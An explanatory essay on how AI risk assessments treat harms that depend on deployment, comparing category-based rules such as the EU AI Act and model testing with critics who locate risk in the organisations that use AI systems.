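# How AI risk assessments handle harms that depend on deployment

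## How AI risk is usually assessed

An AI risk assessment is a procedure for judging how likely and how severe the harms from an AI system are. Assessments are usually done before the system is used, and some laws require them. AI companies run their own before they release a new model, and a hospital or bank may run one before it starts using a product. The methods differ widely in what they examine, but they share a set of ideas, most of which are older than AI and come from product safety and financial supervision.

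### Risk, hazard and harm

In everyday speech a risk is anything that might go wrong. Assessors use the word more narrowly, for a combination of how probable a harm is and how bad it would be. The European Union's AI Act, in *Article 3*, defines risk in those terms. So does the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, in *Framing Risk* (2023). The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them:

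- An error that strikes 1 case in 100 and costs €100 carries an expected loss of €1 per case.
- An error that strikes 1 case in 10,000 and costs €50,000 carries an expected loss of €5 per case.

Multiplying likelihood by severity makes the rarer error the larger risk. Neither definition requires this calculation, and many organisations plot likelihood against severity on a grid instead, so they don't have to assign a monetary value to an injury.

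A hazard is something that could cause damage, while a harm is damage that has happened to someone. A fuller account of risk, familiar from research on disasters and climate change, also includes three factors that affect how a hazard leads to harm: exposure (who or what the hazard can reach), vulnerability (how badly it would damage them) and response (what people do about it, including what they do badly or too late).

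Software might wrongly mark 1 in 100 bank customers as fraudsters and freeze their accounts. One bank runs it on 1,000 customers and employs a clerk who catches nine of every ten mistakes before the freeze takes effect, so one innocent customer loses access to their money. Another bank runs it on 10,000 customers with nobody checking, so 100 innocent customers lose access. The hazard is the same at both banks, but the second bank's greater exposure multiplies the number of people harmed by ten, and its lack of response multiplies it by ten again. How badly each person is harmed also depends on their vulnerability. A customer with a second account can manage through a week-long freeze that would leave someone else unable to pay rent.

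Assessment frameworks cover these components unevenly. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, mapped sixteen frameworks that governments, companies and non-profit groups had published by November 2022. Their fourth component, "mitigation risk", concerns countermeasures, as response does. They recorded hazard, exposure and vulnerability for nearly all the frameworks, but mitigation risk for only two, one from the government of New South Wales and one from the Dutch association ECP. Several of the sixteen have since changed, so the count describes the frameworks as they stood at that early stage.

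Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, objects to the formula itself. Following the legal scholar Julia Black, Fry separates risk from uncertainty and argues that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate either the probability or the size of the damage. Fry adds that choosing which harms to count means choosing whose interests matter. NIST accepts part of the first point, saying that failure to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low, and that laboratory measurements may not match what happens in operation. The formula is still useful for putting questions in order, but a score based on guessed probabilities looks more precise than it is.

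### Models, systems and deployments

Much confusion about AI risk comes from failing to distinguish between models, systems and deployments. The model is the trained program. The system is the model plus its interface, tools, data, settings and filters. A deployment is one instance of the system in use, including the organisation's staff and procedures and the people its decisions affect. For example, if two law firms use the same legal research product, built on one language model, and a senior lawyer checks every citation at one firm but nobody does at the other, there is one model, one system and two deployments.

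The distinction between assessing a model and assessing its use mattered less when developers built a new model for each problem. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) recall that a model for approving loans or spotting cancerous cells had one job, so assessing the model more or less meant assessing the use. Foundation models can take on many different tasks, so this is no longer true. Suppose a model rarely produces a false summary. Its errors hardly matter to someone who wants the gist of a film review, but the same error rate may matter a great deal to someone who needs a summary of a legal contract.

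Responsibility is similarly divided between the developer (the "provider" in EU law), who builds the model or system, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that writes its own credit software is both developer and deployer. When the two are separate, each tends to lack information the other has. NIST observes that developers often have no information about how customers will use a system. Deployers may not realise that their use brings risks the developer never considered, and the developer may not disclose how it measured the risks it did consider.

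### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Product safety law has long dealt with the problem of assessing a product before anyone uses it. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), better known as the Machinery Directive, requires the manufacturer of a machine, such as a bench saw, to assess its risks before selling it. The manufacturer first defines the machine's limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then identifies the hazards, estimates each risk from its probability and severity, and decides whether to reduce it. To reduce a risk, the manufacturer must first design out the danger as far as possible, then add protection against what remains, and finally warn users about any risk that is left.

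In the directive, intended use means use in line with the instructions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse means use outside the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as a joiner taking the guard off because it slows him down. KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a short note from the German commission on occupational safety and standards, describes this as "expected use", which is perhaps a more accurate name, since makers know that people will do it.

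The AI Act adopts both ideas with small changes. Intended purpose is the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as shown by what the provider wrote in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Foreseeable misuse now includes interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The legal definition therefore covers context, but as the developer describes it in advance.

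The developer of a general-purpose assistant has a harder time foreseeing how its product will be used than a saw-maker does. *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, published by CEE Legal Matters, gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant Copilot, but someone at a customer company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The customer would have changed the intended purpose and could become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing, although the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed the duties that would follow. It is also fair to ask whether Microsoft should have foreseen the misuse, since screening CVs is among the first things an office would try.

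### Three families of method

Lists of use categories group AI systems by purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and attach a ban or a set of duties to each category. The EU AI Act is the best-known example. Piorkowski and colleagues cite a much smaller one, New York City's Local Law 144, which has a single category, hiring and promotion. Automated decision tools in that category need a bias audit, and job candidates and employees must receive notice of them. To apply such a list, an assessor mainly needs to know what the system is for. AI companies write similar lists of what customers may not do with their products.

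Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do. A developer commits in advance to strengthen safeguards or withhold the model if test results reach a set level. Much of this testing concerns uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Methods for measuring uplift are still unsettled, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on the subject for public comment in late November. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a label that some US agencies now use for AI.) The AI Act also uses capability, tying what it calls systemic risk to general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

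Organisational frameworks examine how an institution manages an AI system, including who answers for it, who checks its output and who can switch it off. Finance has worked this way for years. Fry describes the "three lines of defence" in Australian financial regulation, in which business managers own the risks they take, separate specialists challenge them, and independent reviewers tell the board whether the arrangement works. The US bank supervisor OCC (2026) has given its examiners a related framework for AI that covers permitted use, risk tiers, human control, outside vendors and reporting. As the permitted-use component suggests, an organisational framework can contain a list of permitted uses, so the families of frameworks overlap in practice.

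### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is the most widely applicable of the organisational frameworks. It is voluntary and covers any sector. NIST released it on January 26, 2023 and is now revising it. Its central chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Most organisations start with Govern, which also applies throughout the other functions. Here an organisation assigns roles, trains staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and makes senior executives responsible for decisions about risk. It also sets up ways to identify incidents and share information about them, prepares for failures in systems it has bought, and plans how to retire a system safely.

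In NIST's Map function, the organisation establishes the context in which an AI system will be used. It records the system's intended purpose, the settings in which it will run, and the laws and expectations that apply there. It also describes the users, the other people the system may affect, and the business reason for having it. The organisation then examines the limits of the system's knowledge, how people will use and oversee its output, whether the operators are competent to do so, and what financial or other harm an error would cause. For each impact it estimates likelihood and magnitude, drawing on past uses in similar contexts, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. This should give the organisation enough information for an initial decision on whether to proceed, and NIST expects it to repeat the exercise as circumstances change.

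Measure covers testing before deployment and regularly during it. The organisation should test performance under conditions similar to those of the deployment and record any risk that it cannot measure. Manage covers how the organisation uses the findings to prioritise, monitor and respond to risks. If severe harm is already occurring, or the risk is otherwise unacceptable, NIST advises safely stopping development and deployment until the organisation can control the risk.

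In principle, a standard assessment already has a place for much of what distinguishes one deployment from another. The weakness of NIST's framework is that it requires little. NIST states that its actions are not a checklist and lets organisations select the parts that suit their resources. It also leaves the level of acceptable risk to the organisation, its sector and the law. Two hospitals could both follow the framework conscientiously and reach opposite decisions about the same product. A hospital could also write a sentence under every heading of the Map function and learn nothing from doing so.

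### Two meanings of "use case"

Almost everyone who writes about AI risk agrees that it depends on the use case, but they don't all mean the same thing by the phrase. Piorkowski and colleagues use it for the kind of domain that regulations name, such as "hiring and promotion" or "law enforcement". NIST means something close to one deployment when it writes of someone deploying a pre-trained model "in a specific use case". It is clearer to call the first a use category and the second a deployment.

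Piorkowski and colleagues describe some of the levels of detail between a broad category and a full description of a deployment. Within the category of hiring and promotion, they identify a specific use, analyzing videos of job interviews. They then describe the context of that use: who interacts with the model, who receives the output and what the output goes into. If the employer sends the analysis outside the company, new risks arise even though the category and use have not changed. A full description of the deployment would also include whether a rejected applicant can appeal and whether anyone reads the appeal.

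Much of the dispute about AI risk assessment comes from two readings of the phrase "risk depends on the use case". Some people take it to mean that risk varies by category of use, so they want a better list of categories, while others take it to mean that risk varies by deployment, so they want to examine the organisation using the system.

### Why sorting by category is practical

People who treat good and bad uses as separable assume that a rule-maker can distinguish them in advance by type, so that a permitted use may go ahead whoever carries it out. They can still accept that a permitted use may cause harm and attach conditions to it, as the AI Act does for its high-risk systems. But they assume that the type of use provides most of the information needed to decide how much scrutiny a system deserves.

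Risk-based regulation appeals to regulators mainly because it saves resources. Fry traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policy-makers wanted to relieve industry of rules they saw as excessive and to direct limited staff to where they were most needed. Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, whose analysis Fry follows, divide the regulator's job into five tasks: identify who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and tie each category to institutions and resources. The sorting lets an authority with a few dozen inspectors oversee thousands of firms, because the inspectors can leave most of them alone.

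Companies benefit too. A start-up can find out which rules apply before it writes any code, and legal certainty for investors is one of the AI Act's official aims. A developer with too many customers to visit can publish one policy for all of them. Testing also takes less work because, as Piorkowski and colleagues point out, an organisation that has identified a model's own risks can reuse the result when it puts the model to a new purpose, and assess only the new use and its context.

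Any method that assesses deployments one by one has to give up some of these savings. The savings also depend on the deployments within a category being similar enough for one verdict to apply to all of them, which the critics deny.

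## The argument that harm depends on the deployment

The critics of category lists and model tests include computer scientists, lawyers and safety engineers, and they want different reforms. They share an argument, though, which runs in four steps:

1. The same model, put to the same category of use, can be harmless in one deployment and harmful in another.
2. The difference lies in who uses it, what the organisation rewards them for, which institutional safeguards surround it, and whether the reporting process brings warnings to someone who can act on them.
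3. Assessments that sort uses by category, or that test a model before release, do not observe these things.
4. Their verdicts can therefore mislead, either by clearing a system that will do harm in some hands or by holding back one that would have been safe in others.

### An illustration with invented figures

Splitting the likelihood in the usual risk formula into parts, and counting the people affected, shows where a deployment makes a difference:

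expected harm = people affected × error rate × share of errors not caught × damage per uncaught error

Three hypothetical city councils buy the same system to decide applications for disabled parking permits. Each council receives 10,000 applications a year from people who qualify, and the model wrongly refuses 5% of them, or 500. A wrong refusal that nobody corrects costs the applicant €400 in taxi fares. The councils differ only in what happens after a refusal.

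| Council's procedure | Errors caught by staff review | Remaining errors caught on appeal | Share not caught | People harmed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review and a working appeal | 70% | 50% | 15% | 75 | €30,000 |
| No review, an appeal few people use | 0% | 30% | 70% | 350 | €140,000 |
| No review and no appeal | 0% | 0% | 100% | 500 | €200,000 |

The council with no review and no appeal causes nearly seven times as much harm as the careful council. A test of the model would give the same error rate for all three councils, and a list of use categories would put them in the same category. Halving the error rate would reduce the harm at all three, but the council with no review and no appeal would still cause €100,000 of harm, over three times as much as the careful council caused with the original model.

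These figures are made up, so they show only that results can vary this much, not how often they do. The formula also treats its four quantities as independent, which they probably aren't. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI development with past industrial disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy). They say that people employed as a backup to automation generally do the job badly, because they become complacent and lose track of what is going on. If that is right, a more accurate model could raise the share of errors that nobody catches, since a reviewer who almost never finds a mistake may stop looking for one.

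### What a model cannot see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that most safety questions can't be answered without context. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link. The model has no access to that page, so a developer could stop it from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

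The same difficulty arises with disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. They add that someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology. They conclude that the main defences belong where attackers use the output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

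Narayanan and Kapoor's premise weakens as a model takes over more of the job. They imagine an AI system that scans social media profiles, writes a phishing email, takes over the victim's account, copies out the data and hides the traces. Such a system would have most of the context that an email-writing chatbot lacks. They also argued in March 2024 that information about biological weapons was already on the internet and that laboratory work was the hard part, but this is reassuring only while models give little help with laboratory work.

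The essay says it is mainly about misuse and that its argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. It also accepts that studying the model makes sense when the harm comes from people relying on wrong legal or medical advice. The parking permit example is closer to these harms than to misuse, so the critics need other support for their claim about ordinary mistakes by well-meaning organisations.

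### Moving a system to a new setting

Some of that support comes from research on fairness. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe five "traps" for people who try to build fair software without considering the society it will operate in. One is the portability trap, the failure to see that a solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. If they are right, a system's good record in one organisation is weak evidence that it will do well in another.

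The framing trap is the related mistake of defining the problem too narrowly around the software. *Science and Technology Studies*, an online teaching text on the five traps, gives the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction. The judge's decision determines what happens to the defendant, so a fair prediction doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. Two courts could receive identical predictions and treat defendants differently.

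Boeing reused a subsystem from a military tanker, the KC-46, in its 737 MAX-8, and told regulators that the subsystem's successful performance in the tanker was sufficient evidence that it worked. According to Kroll and colleagues, the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. The case supports the warning about relying on evidence from another deployment, but it doesn't cleanly test the first step of the critics' argument, because both the subsystem and its surroundings had changed.

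### Safety as a property of the whole system

The oldest version of the argument comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in aircraft, power plants and other complex systems. One of its pioneers, Nancy Leveson, holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Reliability means that a component does what its specification requires, while safety means that the whole system, including the people in it, avoids unacceptable losses.

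*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives an example of each half of Leveson's claim. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still do grave harm, because an accurate system is more useful to a government that wants to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, yet flying is safe, because airlines update the forecasts with live measurements and train their pilots for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that a model cannot be safe in isolation.

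Leveson also defines a hazard more precisely than most AI assessors do, as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For the permit model, the hazard would be a state in which a wrong refusal stands and the applicant cannot challenge it, so a wrong refusal would not be a hazard if a reviewer always corrected it. Designers can then set a constraint on the whole system, such as "no refusal takes effect until the appeal period ends", and decide who must enforce it.

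In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe lists four conditions that whoever controls a process must meet, whether the controller is a person or a machine:

- It has a goal that includes the safety constraints.
- It can act on the process.
- It can observe the state of the process through feedback.
- It has an accurate model of how the process behaves.

Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The Dutch data protection authority found that officials had used a risk classification system. The officials could act on the families, but they did not know what a false accusation would do to a household and had no safeguard to prevent one. In Dobbe's view, designers who had included those consequences in their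 analysis would have seen the need for legal protection and a fair way to dispute the verdict.

The scandal strongly supports the premise about institutional safeguards, but it also offers some support for the opposing view. Dobbe reports that the algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income, and testing could in principle have found this discrimination before any official used the system.

### Incentives and warnings

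Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that a low-risk system can become a high-risk one when an organisation's incentives change, even if its software stays the same. The working paper offers no data, but the mechanism is easy to illustrate. In a bad budget year, the careful council might tell its reviewers to clear forty refusals an hour instead of ten. The written procedure would still include a review, but the reviewers would catch a much smaller share of errors. Paz adds that firms also adapt to the risk categories themselves, designing or relabelling products so that they fall outside the strict ones.

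The premise about warnings comes from Kroll and colleagues. When a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that a rise in interest rates would damage the bank's bond holdings, the department changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run on deposits. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but managers at NASA and its contractor launched anyway. Kroll and colleagues conclude that dissenters need more than permission to dissent. They also need protected channels, standing, and "real capacity to affect decisions."

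Accident histories like these show that a broken reporting process can be fatal, but an assessor can't use them to estimate how much it raises the risk. Investigators look for ignored warnings after a disaster and usually find some. They seldom study organisations that ignored similar warnings and had no disaster.

### Starting from the harm

Mulligan, Marda and Wang argue in *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, March 2026) that current assessments miss a lot because most governance frameworks let each company reduce the hazards in the part it makes. The model developer tests the model and the software firm tests its filter, but nobody checks whether their combined effort reduces harm to anyone. Mulligan, Marda and Wang object particularly to "if-then" reasoning, in which assessors pick a hazardous capability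 and work forward to the damage it might do. They want assessors to begin with the harm and work backwards through everything that contributes to it.

The essay uses Hurricane Katrina as a comparison, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. The official response concentrated on the broken levees, and New Orleans received a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weak public services and decaying infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths, and better levees fix neither. Still, reducing the biggest single hazard may well be the best use of money, and the essay doesn't estimate how many lives the other repairs would have saved.

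Mulligan and colleagues try out their method on image-based sexual abuse, which covers both real intimate pictures shared without consent and fake ones made with AI. Starting from the victims, they identify distinct harms and ask who is best placed to prevent each:

- Real abuse images can end up in the data that developers use to train models. The firms that compile the data control what goes in, and organisations such as StopNCII.org, which work directly with victims, hold databases that help to identify the images.
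- A model can produce a fake intimate image of a real person. Here the model's developer can test for the problem and filter the output, though it needs outside help to define what counts as abuse.
- People can circulate the images. Search engines can delist them and payment companies can cut off sites that sell them. Under the US Take It Down Act of 2025, platforms must have a process for removing an image after a victim reports it.

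A test of the image model would cover only one of these harms. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for lawmakers, follows a similar order, starting with which harm a law should address, then covering how to design the intervention and which actor to target. However, Mulligan and colleagues describe promises and laws without giving figures on whether the abuse fell as a result. Their example also leaves the model's developer with an important job, so it mainly supports adding to model assessment rather than abandoning it.

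They also acknowledge that some existing frameworks already cover more than the model, including NIST's framework and the US government's rules for its own agencies. The claim that standard assessments do not observe the deployment is therefore too broad. But before launch, an assessor normally gets only a description of the staff and procedures, and can't tell from it whether the reviewer will read the file.

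### Replies in defence of models and categories

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agrees with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their general rule. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings. He adds that finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either option don't help.

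O'Keefe replies that the critics tend to confuse where harm comes from with where someone can most easily prevent it. The harm from a wrong permit refusal depends heavily on the council, but the developer can reduce the error rate once and help every council, including those that would never have hired a reviewer. Kroll and colleagues themselves provide an example of a fault that deployers inherit. A widely cited US healthcare model used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. Black patients had received less expensive care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A hospital would have been unlikely to spot this by watching its own staff, whereas a change to the model would reach every hospital.

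Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are wrong however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. They first listed non-consensual intimate images of adults as another exception, then withdrew the example because a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think that refusing all nude images is a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers. That concession means a developer can sensibly block a whole class of output without knowing the context, if the harm is serious and the lost uses have little value. A reader who teaches law made a similar objection, based on product regulation, in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. People can misuse aeroplanes and medicines, but governments still regulate the properties of both so that they are safe in ordinary use.

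Capabilities that no deployer can contain are a more serious problem for the critics. Every safeguard in the permit example depends on a council that wants to avoid mistakes. Someone who uses a model to attack a power grid is the deployer, and won't appoint a reviewer. In the formula, the share of errors not caught becomes the share of attacks that nobody stops, and one successful attack may do so much damage that even a tiny share is unacceptable. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall the copies. A model able to act on its own could also cause damage during training or testing, when there is no deployment to examine. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, criticizes many policy proposals for not accounting for the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely.

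The critics' answers to this are incomplete. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about the risk "from AI" and regard disasters caused by future systems as speculation that distracts from existing ones. That is a judgement about priorities and does not answer the reply. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a better answer. They argue that controlling which advanced systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it obstructs good uses along with bad ones. They recommend that society also adapt, by reducing the damage that a given capability does once it is available. However, they present adaptation as a complement to controls on development, and a society needs time to adapt. Testing a model's capabilities is one way to find out how much time there is. Narayanan and Kapoor want to use adversarial testing in this way, as an early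 warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

Assessing every deployment would also be expensive. A popular model may have hundreds of thousands of deployments, and each one changes when a manager leaves or a backlog builds up. Examining them all properly would take more inspectors than any government employs. A list of categories lets a start-up know early on how its product will be treated, but it couldn't predict how an inspector would judge customers it doesn't have yet. Two inspectors might also judge the same customer differently. Large organisations could cope with this uncertainty more easily than small ones, which might avoid useful systems altogether.

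Defenders of categories can add that some rules have to apply before anyone is hurt. A benefits agency can repay money it wrongly withheld, but repayment doesn't restore a home that a family has lost. If regulators waited for evidence from each deployment, that evidence would come from harm to the people in the early ones. A society may also want to forbid some uses however well an organisation runs them. In Dobbe's example of a persecuting government, better procedures would make things worse for the victims. A category rule can ban such a use outright. For uses that remain legal, the rule can require a reviewer and an appeal, which incorporates part of the critics' case.

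The critics recognise that their argument makes responsibility harder to assign. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people like to treat safety as a property of models partly because it keeps accountability simple. If the model fails its guarantee, the developer is responsible. If harm depends on everyone involved, a careless developer can blame the customer, and the customer can blame an employee. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. In their example, prosecutors charged the safety driver after an Uber test car killed a cyclist in 2018, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the cyclist.

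Developers also influence how people use their products. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged while Autopilot is on. US accident investigators found that the car's design had let the driver disengage for long periods, as Dobbe recounts. An assessor who attributed the driver's inattention only to the deployment would have missed the design's role in it.

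### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, show how the two views might fit together. They use "upstream" safety to mean assessing a general model's capabilities without a particular application in mind. "Downstream" safety is the traditional kind, in which engineers assess a product for the setting where people will use it. The paper's example is the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance workers, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they come near.

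McDermid and colleagues propose that upstream testers tell downstream engineers how a model tends to fail, and that the engineers work out what each failure would mean in their setting. For example, models often perform worse when conditions differ from their training data. If a self-driving car trained in France were to be used in Germany, the engineers would ask which road signs look different, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether the signs are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

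A safety case would combine the findings into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular application in a defined environment. One module would cover the model and another the wider system, including human oversight. Each deployer would add evidence about its own environment to the developer's evidence about the model. The safety case would also help interpret test results that mean little on their own. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations or fewer, while attempts to bypass a language model's safeguards succeeded tens of per cent of the time in published tests. Whether that rate is intolerable depends on what the model can access and what other safeguards are in place.

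McDermid and colleagues treat dangers that spread beyond any one application separately. They compare these dangers to an aircraft engine bursting and cutting the power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. Examples would be the theft of a model's weights, or a fault that hit the booking systems for every form of transport at the same time. A shipping regulator has neither the legal power nor the staff to deal with such dangers, so McDermid and colleagues would give them to a national AI regulator. The shipping regulator would still judge how ships use AI, and the two bodies would exchange information.

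This division of labour answers O'Keefe's question about where to intervene better than either slogan does, but much of it is still a research proposal. Engineers do most traditional safety analysis by hand, which McDermid and colleagues call intractable at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI. They have also found it hard to assess a component for every possible use, even one with far fewer uses than a language model. When one of them advised on an electric motor for cars, the analysis had to cover different numbers of motors in different positions.

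### What real deployments can test

The critics' argument starts from the claim that outcomes vary while the model and the category stay the same, and records of actual deployments can test this. The best evidence comes from organisations that use similar systems for the same task but follow different routines, such as hospitals where different staff read the output, or police forces with different rules for acting on a face match. If their results hardly differ, the claim is wrong. If the results differ widely, researchers still need to find out whether safeguards and incentives explain the gap, or whether the systems were less alike than they seemed.

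Single cases can test the claim about misleading verdicts if documents written before the outcome show the assessor's likely verdict. A welfare agency that assesses its model thoroughly and then tries it on real applicants gives the assessment a fair chance to succeed. Cases where a company noticed a danger and had to decide whether to tell the police can test the claim about reporting, although nobody can be certain what an earlier report would have prevented.

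Case studies can't show how common any of this is, because researchers and journalists choose cases where something interesting happened. They also provide little evidence about catastrophic capabilities. Years of careful deployments would not show that a much more capable model is safe to release, nor would a scandal at one welfare office show that testing such a model is a waste of time.

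## The EU AI Act: classifying systems by intended use

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI by category of use. It covers almost every sector and applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. A company's obligations depend mainly on its system's risk tier, which depends mainly on the system's intended purpose.

An assessor checks in order of strictness, first for banned practices, then for high-risk uses and any exemption from them, and finally for transparency duties. Almost no duties apply to a system outside all of these categories. The bans and transparency duties are already in force. The high-risk duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody knows yet how well they work.

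### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans certain AI practices. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, some predictions of whether a particular person will commit a crime, indiscriminate scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in education.

Whether the Act bans a practice can depend on the system's purpose and the harm it causes. Emotion recognition in the workplace, for example, is banned unless it is used for medical or safety reasons, in which case the system is high-risk. The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that companies therefore have to do some of the risk assessment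 themselves before they know whether a ban applies.

According to guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, the workplace ban extends to job applicants. Software that studies a candidate's face during a video interview to judge how excited they are about the job would be illegal, while software that searches a transcript of the interview for relevant experience would be legal but high-risk.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

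A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use. The European Commission's online guide to the Act includes the text of both rules on its page *Article 6*.

The product route builds on older EU safety legislation, listed in Annex I, for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the legislation requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. A safety component is a part that exists to prevent danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that decides whether a lift's doors may close would probably qualify, while software that shortens the wait for the lift would not.

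The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including public benefits, credit and some insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system used in one of these areas is high-risk only if its specific use is on the list. The employment entry covers recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers, so it doesn't include software that plans a staff canteen's menu. Some entries also depend on who deploys the system. Judging whether someone qualifies for a benefit is on the list when it is done by a public authority or on its behalf.

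Developers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties. They must manage risks throughout each system's life, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, design it so that people can oversee it, write instructions for deployers and monitor how it performs after sale.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A developer can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk tier if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. At least one of four conditions must hold:

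- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in people's past decisions, or departures from those patterns, and is not meant to replace or influence their completed assessments without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system never qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people, that is, if it uses personal data to evaluate things about them, such as their likely performance at work.

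Of the classification rules, these conditions come closest to covering human oversight, but they concern the role the developer designs the system to play, so the tier is the same whether or not a reviewer actually reads anything.

Developers decide for themselves whether their system meets the conditions. They must write down their reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to regulators on request. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this invites "risk hacking", in which a company chooses how it measures risk, or adjusts the features it measures, to reach a lower tier. They also note that neither the Act nor the guidelines they examined contains a specific method for calculating risk.

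The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on high-risk classification and released a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission had apparently not adopted one by early December. Even the final version will not be binding. The draft's opening chapter, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

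The draft is still the best evidence of how regulators will read Article 6. According to a summary on the law firm Wilson Sonsini's blog, WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission may treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose product's intended purpose if the developer doesn't clearly exclude them, and a generic disclaimer is not enough. A developer in Microsoft's position in the earlier Copilot example would therefore need more than a standard contract clause. Reasonably foreseeable misuse does not by itself form part of the intended purpose, so it doesn't determine whether a system is high-risk, though developers of high-risk systems must plan for it.

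The draft also makes classification depend on context. Software that grades university students is high-risk, but the same kind of software in a language-learning app is not, because the app doesn't lead to a qualification. The distinction is sensible, and the critics would agree. However, context here means a type of setting, which a developer can describe before it has any customers. The draft would classify the software the same way at two universities even if only one let students contest a grade.

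### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 deals with deception. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, developers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must usually disclose it. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones, as they do for a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants.

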